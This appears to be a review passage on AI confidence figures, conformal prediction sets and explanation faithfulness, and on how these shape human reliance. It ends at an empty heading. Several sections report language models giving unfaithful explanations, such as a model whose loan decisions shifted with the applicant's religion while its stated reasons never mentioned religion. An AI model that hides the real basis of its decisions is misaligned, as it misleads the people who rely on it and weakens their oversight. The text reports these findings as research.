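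Steyvers and colleagues compared how well language models and their readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. For participants who read the models' normal explanations, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

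In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and included phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's own probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers selected this subset from existing data and didn't test a working system. People's own answers didn't become more accurate, probably because few of them knew the subjects well enough to improve on the model.

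*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar benefit from hedging when 210 people judged whether an AI had placed puzzle pieces correctly. Those who saw generic messages rated right and wrong placements the same on a scale of 0 to 100. The ratings differed by 17 points with more detailed messages and by 28 points with hedged ones.

### When the confidence is wrong

Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens when people see misleading confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five answer options each. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was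 misleading on seven, where it was low for a right answer or high for a wrong one, and medium on the other five.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful confidence labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Low-confidence labels on right answers were particularly harmful. Participants who had started with a wrong answer were more likely to reject the AI's right answer than to accept it when the label was low (odds ratio 5.96), and less likely when it was high (0.53). High-confidence labels on wrong answers also led some participants to abandon a right answer, but most kept theirs. Participants rated the AI as somewhat more useful when the label was high than when it was low (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Ratings differed much less between helpful and misleading labels (2.21 against 2.09).

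Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but they were far more informative than calibration requires. A real calibrated system would be wrong on 20% of the answers it marks "80%", and those wrong answers would carry the same label as the right ones. The experiment therefore shows how closely people follow confidence labels, but probably overstates how much people would gain from calibrating a real model. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have affected the result.

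Li and Steyvers (2026) asked in *Learning to Trust* whether people can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials, in which they watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct and earned a cent if it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy.

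| Confidence figures | Best rule for believing the AI | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Figure above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Figure above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Figure above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Figure below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence figures that were consistently too high or too low within 50 trials, which took about nine minutes. Those with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed figures were much harder to correct for. Late in the experiment, 44% of the participants who saw them were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

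Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with a formula for v, the accuracy that a person expects when the AI states confidence c:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its figures. After each trial, both change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. According to the fitted model, people first expected an AI that stated 50% to be right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, b fell sharply. With reversed figures, successful learners ended with a negative w, so a higher figure made them trust the answer less. The others ended with a w near zero, meaning they had stopped using the figures.

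These conditions were very favourable for learning, because participants found out the truth after every trial and an ideal judge using only the figures could have been right 97% of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts the AUROC of language models' confidence on realistic factual questions at about 0.70 to 0.85, so the figures people see in everyday use are much noisier. Practice will not help with a system that gives every answer the same figure.

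### Answer sets, abstention and handing over

An interface can replace the figure with a short list of answers. Conformal prediction, which Hullman and colleagues describe, builds the list so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs examples with known answers that the model didn't train on:

1. For each of 99 such examples, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1.
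2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new case, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2.

If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the list contains the first two. The method works because the new case's result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but only if the new case comes from the same source as the examples. The 90% is an average across cases, so the lists could contain the right reading for 99% of typed forms and only 81% of handwritten ones.

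*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which people made better decisions with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists of the same coverage. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), a study of 600 people, conformal sets lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of image and raised it on unfamiliar ones, compared with a fixed number of top answers. Conformal sets may be most useful as a warning. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, one patient's set contained three tumour subtypes, which showed that doctors needed another test before choosing a treatment.

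A system can also abstain, which means giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This can discard many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have lost about 28%. They recommend giving uncertain answers in hedged language instead, with the strength of the hedge matching how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again.

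In many settings, abstaining means handing the case to a person. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to pass cases to one of several experts, without training a separate routing model. It also describes earlier work by Babbar and colleagues, in which the system hands over some cases and offers the expert a list of answers for the rest. Handing over a case only helps if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. The lay participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues probably wouldn't have been. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

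### What a figure leaves out

A calibration test measures calibration only on the cases it includes. If a new kind of form arrives, the program may still print "95%" beside a reading that is little better than a guess. An answer set or an abstention rule based on the same probabilities has the same weakness.

Some errors also don't lower the model's confidence. Repeating a question measures how consistent the model is, and a model that has learned a falsehood from its training data may give the same wrong answer every time. Yona and colleagues cite several studies of such confident errors, and argue that the model often lacks the information needed to catch them. If the reader believes the same falsehood, a high confidence figure makes them even less likely to check. The figure also doesn't reflect what only the reader can see, such as the photographs attached to some of the clerk's claims.

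A confidence score doesn't show why the program is unsure. A score of 60% might mean that the handwriting is smudged or that the program has never processed this type of form. A clearer scan would help only in the first case.

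## Showing what an output is based on

A confidence figure can warn an insurance clerk that a program is unsure about a claim, but she can't correct the program without knowing what its output is based on. Suppose it has flagged a claim as probable fraud. It could account for this in seven ways:

| Kind of explanation | Example | What the clerk could correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | The missing receipt added 1.2 to the fraud score. | How much a missing receipt counts |
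| Counterfactual | With a receipt, the claim would have passed. | Whether a receipt should change the decision |
| Influential training examples | The score is high mainly because of three past claims. | A wrong label on a past claim |
| Named concepts | The damage doesn't match the description. | Whether this is true of the claim |
| Cited source | The policy excludes water damage in section 4. | An outdated or irrelevant passage |
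| Self-explanation | "The invoice is dated after the repair." | Any stated reason, by replying in words |
| Description of internal activity | The model was treating the invoice as a forgery. | The description, which software can turn into a change inside the model |

### Features, examples, concepts and sources

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a linear model, the clerk could work this out by hand. Suppose the program flags a claim whenever this score is above zero:

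score = 0.5 × amount + 1.0 × earlier claims + 1.5 × missing receipt − 0.2 × years as a customer − 4.6

The amount is in thousands of euros, and a missing receipt counts as 1. A customer claims 6,000 euros, has made two earlier claims, has no receipt and has been a customer for five years. The score is 3.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 4.6 = 0.9, so the program flags the claim.

Those first four numbers are one possible attribution. Another compares the claim with the average claim, multiplying each weight by the difference between the two values:

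| Feature | Weight | This claim | Average claim | Weight × value | Weight × difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount (thousands) | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Earlier claims | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Missing receipt | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Years as a customer | −0.2 | 5 | 10 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The average claim scores −3.8, and the last column adds up to 4.7, the difference between −3.8 and 0.9. Both attributions are faithful, but they give opposite signs for the customer's five years. Each year lowers the score, but five years lower it less than the average ten, so the last column shows +1.0. A clerk who saw only that figure might conclude that the program penalises loyal customers, and change a weight that was already right.

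For a neural network, software has to estimate how much each word contributes to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Some methods delete or mask one word at a time and measure how the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Scores for single words can miss combinations, as when a fact-checking model relies on the same name appearing in both a claim and the evidence.

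A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. With a receipt, the claim would have scored −0.6 and passed. It would also have passed with one earlier claim instead of two, or with ten years as a customer instead of five, scoring −0.1 either way. So a single counterfactual can be true and still leave out most of what mattered. Software can search for these changes, or a language model can propose its own. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates a proposed edit by whether it flips the model's prediction, how close it stays to the original text, and how much it overlaps with the evidence people marked as relevant.

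Influence methods trace an output back to the training data. The most direct way is to retrain the model without one past claim and see how the new claim's score changes. Repeating this for every example in a large data set takes too much computation, so software usually estimates the change instead. If a past claim with a strong influence has the wrong label, the clerk can fix the label, but the model changes only when someone retrains or updates it.

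A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "damage doesn't match description", and then computes its answer from them alone. The clerk can correct a wrong concept value, and the model then recomputes its answer.

Whether a cited passage supports an answer is a separate question from whether the model used that passage. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) mentions a method for each. ALCE scores citations by whether the cited passages support the statement, and ContextCite traces which parts of the supplied text the model used. A model could pass the first check by answering from memory and then finding a suitable passage. In that case, replacing the passage with a newer one might not change the answer.

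### Explanations in a language model's own words

A language model can explain itself in ordinary language, either in a reasoning trace before its answer or in a justification afterwards. It generates both one token at a time, like any other text, and this process doesn't guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its answer. Self-explanations are the easiest kind of explanation to correct because people can dispute any of the reasons by replying.

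Other methods describe the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. Sparse autoencoders break this activity into components from a learned dictionary, which someone has to label later, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. Natural language autoencoders produce a written description directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns the numbers at one point in a text into a few paragraphs of English. The second receives only those paragraphs and is trained to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, and the finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the numbers.

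A description can allow good reconstruction without being true. The descriptions are usually right about the theme but can contain made-up details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

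People can also edit a description to change the model's output. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although editing it did not reliably correct the output.

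### Why a plausible explanation can mislead a correction

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either case. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but decided in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

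Either explanation would look reasonable by itself. A loan officer who disagreed with the rejection would probably tell the model to be more lenient about debt. This might get the applicant a loan, but it would also change decisions about other people with similar debts, and religion could still affect the model's decisions.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning could omit a cue that had steered its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depended heavily on the model and the data set, and concluded that people could not trust them in general.

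### Testing a reason by changing it

One way to test faithfulness is to change whatever the explanation refers to:

1. Record the model's answer and its stated reason.
2. Remove or alter the thing that the reason refers to, leaving the rest of the input alone.
3. Ask again and see whether the answer changes.
4. Repeat the test with an unrelated edit of similar size, because any edit can disturb a model.

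To test whether a feature attribution shows what an output is based on, researchers delete the words with the highest scores and check whether the output changes more than it does when they delete other words. They also add a word or hint, see whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

Rastogi used the first version to test the reasons models give for rejecting an answer. The "candidates" in his title are answer options in a quiz, mostly films and people, each with a short profile. A model picked an option, then named one it had ruled out and what was missing from that option's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant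 sentence of similar length had no effect.

The results were mixed. In 25 of about 380 items with four options, the model switched to the rejected option when the missing fact was added but not when the irrelevant sentence was. The reverse happened in 7 items. This difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference was not significant with six options (32 against 15) or with three other models (10 against 6). The clearest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to an option's profile made the model switch to that option more often if it was the rejected option than if it was one the model hadn't mentioned (36 against 9).

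The stated reasons therefore seem to have mattered in some cases, but the experiment can't show how often. A model may have several real reasons for rejecting an option, so removing one might not change its choice. The added facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences, which may explain some of the difference. A simpler check in Rastogi's pilot, which is harder to explain away, found that in about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

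### Testing whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

Another approach is to see whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, the observer should be better able to predict its answer for a younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with a score called normalized simulatability gain:

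gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they eliminate a third of the errors, a gain of 33% (0.10 ÷ 0.30).

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from seven data sets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answers to 7,000 related cases, first without the explanation and then with it. The related cases were real entries from the same data sets, so they avoided the unnatural wording of many earlier tests. For most topics, they differed from the original cases in at most two features.

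Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, a gain of 11–37%. The average gain was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%).

An explanation might help only because it adds sensible information about the case, even if it doesn't reflect the model's own reasoning. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced gains of 30–36%, depending on the model family, and the substitutes produced gains of 28–33%. The advantage of self-explanations was consistent but only 2 to 4 percentage points, which suggests that they contain some information about the model's decisions that other models lack. Substitutes from a model that had access to only the question and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

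Some explanations were seriously misleading. Depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading 5–15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Someone who tried to correct its principle about inaction would have been correcting a reason that didn't decide the case.

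The predictors in this study were models, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61% to 63%, but raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Two language models doing the same kind of task gained about 15 and 30 percentage points in accuracy. On the questions people answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so model predictors are a poor substitute for human readers.

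Descriptions of a model's internal activity may not help predict whether an edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders and similar tools were no better for this than the transcript alone.

### Finding reasons that models leave out

Both tests start from the reasons in an explanation, so they can easily miss a factor that the explanation omits. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such factors. A language model reads a small sample of cases and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many cases, one with the attribute strengthened and one with it weakened or removed. The tested model then decides both versions. The method reports an attribute as a hidden factor if it shifts decisions in one direction by a statistically significant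 amount and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

They applied this to seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. All seven models had at least one hidden factor. In hiring, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, without citing gender or race as a reason. These effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. Some models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone or by people with better English.

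To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply biases either secretly or openly. The method caught 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It can only find attributes that the first model proposes, and the rewriting may have changed more than the intended attribute in some cases. A factor can also be hidden without being unfair, so someone still has to decide whether it should count.

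These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. A factor that changes one decision in 25 has little effect on how well an observer can predict a model overall, so an explanation can describe the model's main criteria fairly well and still omit a factor that matters a great deal to an applicant. A person correcting the model may be able to adjust the main criteria through such an explanation, but won't find the omitted factor there.

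Whether models acknowledge an influence also depends on how it reaches them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested this with cues about users' preferences. More reasoning effort made OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models less likely to follow a preference without mentioning it, but the effect was inconsistent in other models.

### Training models to give faithful reasons

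Ordinary training mostly rewards good answers and does little to check whether the stated reasons are faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded faithful reasons directly. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly". If the answer changes to Jordan wanting to take the credit, the explanation earns a reward only if it mentions "secretly", and if the answer stays the same, only if it leaves the word out.

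The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between whether an added word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A score of 1 means the two always go together, and 0 means they are unrelated. On new questions with added words, training raised the score from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The paper reports 0.66 and 0.61 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but it gives the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be an error.

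That other method taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. They became much better at detecting this influence, but when they had to explain a decision, they still often wrote that the word had made no difference.

The improvement was also fairly narrow. Llama models trained on added words scored only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Before training, the researchers recorded which words influenced the models' decisions. They never updated this record, although training may have changed those decisions, so part of the gain may come from decisions shifting to fit the old record. They also didn't measure whether the models became worse at the tasks themselves.

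### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Many of these tests assume that if an answer changes after an edit, the edited part must have been a reason for it. But language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and a missing comma can change an answer. If an answer stays the same after researchers remove some words, those words may still have been a reason for it, because the model can fall back on what it learned in training. Artificial edits may also make a model refuse to answer, or contain patterns that it can exploit.

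Careful experiments can deal with some of this. When Rastogi turned off random sampling and repeated 1,264 unedited questions, none of the answers changed. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, because of randomness, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 78% for Qwen3 32B. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. The objection about sensitivity to small edits is harder to answer. In Rastogi's clearest result, an irrelevant sentence could change a model's choice depending on where he put it. Without control sentences, some of these changes would have looked like evidence about the stated reason.

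In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' self-explanations by faithfulness using two measures, and found that the rankings could differ substantially. A single faithfulness score is therefore a weak basis for deciding which explanations to show people.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. However, self-explanations have a small advantage over other models' explanations, and models can be trained to detect what changed their answers. Both findings are evidence against the strongest version of this claim.

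Herrewijnen and colleagues propose paying more attention to whether people can act on an explanation. A doctor, for example, could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis, and check them against the patient's records. Those arguments can be useful even if they played no part in the model's answer. But if someone is trying to correct the model, changing a reason it didn't use may have no effect on its next answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and present usefulness as an addition to faithfulness.

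## How explanations change people's reliance

Many people who see a model's explanation can't change the model. They can only accept or reject its answer, so an explanation helps them if it lets them tell right answers from wrong ones. In several experiments, explanations instead made people accept more of both.

### What an explanation can add

Software usually computes an explanation from the model's input and its output. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved that such an explanation is worthless to a perfectly rational reader who already has both. In simplified notation,

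R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output)

where R is the best average score that anyone could reach with the information in brackets. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell: processing a piece of information can discard some of what it tells you about the truth, but can't add to it. For the same reason, even the output is redundant for a rational reader who sees everything the model saw.

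This imaginary rational reader knows how every possible input relates to the truth. Real readers overlook details, misjudge how much they matter and run out of time. An explanation can make information easier for them to find and use. It can also supply a fact they didn't know, such as the policy clause that applies to a claim. The rational reader would already have taken that fact into account.

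Guo and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much an explanation could add. Suppose that 60 of the insurance clerk's 100 claims are genuine, and that someone who made perfect use of the files would judge 90 correctly. The clerk judges 78 correctly with the program's answers but no explanations, and 81 when explanations are added.

| Measure | What it compares | The clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
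| Theoretic value | Perfect use of the files, and giving every claim the same answer | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Human-complementary value | Perfect use of the files, and what her own decisions already achieve | 90 − 78 = 12 |
| Behavioural value | Her score with explanations, and her score without them | 81 − 78 = 3 |

The explanations achieved a quarter of the 12 available points. The theoretic value depends only on the task, so researchers can calculate it before designing any explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much.

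In a medical example, a doctor uses a chest X-ray and other patient data to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Perfect use of the data would add about 0.12 to the average score. Guo and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation: feature attributions from LIME and from SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), and two kinds of similar past case. Each alone would add much less than 0.12, so the doctor would still have to study the X-ray.

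They also re-analysed two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. The AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their scores.

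In the other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first, to find out what they are missing. Null results are common in this field. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

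### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Bansal and colleagues noticed that explanations improved results in earlier studies only when the AI was more accurate than both the people and the human–AI team, so they used an AI about as accurate as their participants. Its advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

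Whether a persuasive explanation improves decisions depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the share of correct judgements rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the share doesn't change, and if it is right 30% of the time, the share falls by 4 points. So when explanations improve decisions in an experiment with a very accurate AI, they may have done so only by making people accept more answers.

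In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It was 98% accurate until the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP scores for the car's features.

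On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so the advice did more harm than good. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with either kind of switch (0.11 and 0.04), which could easily be chance. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with a higher number of harmful switches. But the researchers randomised only the explanations, so they can't tell whether the beliefs caused the switches.

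Language models usually give supporting details without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these details explanations, without assuming that they describe how the model reached its answer. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers they had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity AI and attributed to a fictional model called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

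Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a problem because a follow-up question is one of the few ways an ordinary user can discover a mistake.

Records of an AI agent's work can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small exploratory study, six participants accepted a wrong result because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Four gave the existence of evidence as a reason, and several had not looked at every screenshot in that evidence.

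### The cost of checking

People usually have to check an answer to find out that it is wrong, which takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier. A link to the relevant clause could save the clerk from reading a forty-page policy, but a list of feature weights would not.

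Kim and colleagues' results for sources fit this account. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself than if the explanation was consistent or missing. A contradiction is easy to detect because the reader doesn't need to look anything up. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. The contradictions also occurred naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

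Making an AI's answers faster to check can also raise people's trust in it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of checking answers: reading the PDF, reading passages that software had retrieved, and using a language model as an aid. People with the language model were faster than those with retrieved passages, with no clear loss of accuracy. They also trusted the AI more than either other group did (by 0.97 and 0.82 standard deviations), although the groups differed only in the tool they used for checking.

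Even showing people detailed evidence may not change what they do. PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims in the source papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts and matches the claims. The reader can see which claims the papers support, which have no match, and what the answer left out.

Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other. The paper defines reliance as

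reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ length of the longer version)

so someone who makes no edits scores 1.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust, but they kept about three-quarters of the draft with or without it. Checking was still slow. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and participants had been told to aim for 20 minutes per task. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

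The reliance score counts edits without measuring whether they were needed. Someone who checks a draft carefully and finds it correct gets the same score as someone who never reads it. The experiment therefore shows that lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but it doesn't show that people left errors in the text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also don't know whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

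Another approach is to divide checking into smaller steps. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people checked facts with an AI's help. When the AI's advice was misleading, judging each intermediate step could lead to better decisions than a single-step workflow. This benefit depended on people judging those steps accurately. Their stated trust in the AI did not change.

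### Arguments on both sides, and what the reader knows

A language model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer as well as a right one, so a convincing case is very little evidence that the answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether adding the case against the answer would help people judge it. Their participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could not solve the problems themselves, but they knew enough to follow an explanation.

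DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered all the problems. Each participant saw four of its right answers and four of its wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
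| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace, by GPT-4o-mini | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer, by DeepSeek V3 | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against, by DeepSeek V3 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces, summaries and one-sided arguments all create false trust, but their figures don't support this, because false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change the acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers, by 4 points.

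People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, at a rate 7 points lower than with no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference this size could easily be chance. The idea is promising but needs testing in a larger experiment.

People's ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to whether it improved their judgement. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the actual traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

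The value of an explanation also depended on what the reader already knew. On problems that people said they could answer immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw two-sided arguments. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 64% with two-sided arguments. On problems they couldn't solve, it was 47% and 57%. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who knows the answer doesn't need the arguments, and someone with partial knowledge may be able to tell which side is stronger.

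### Warnings and forced reflection

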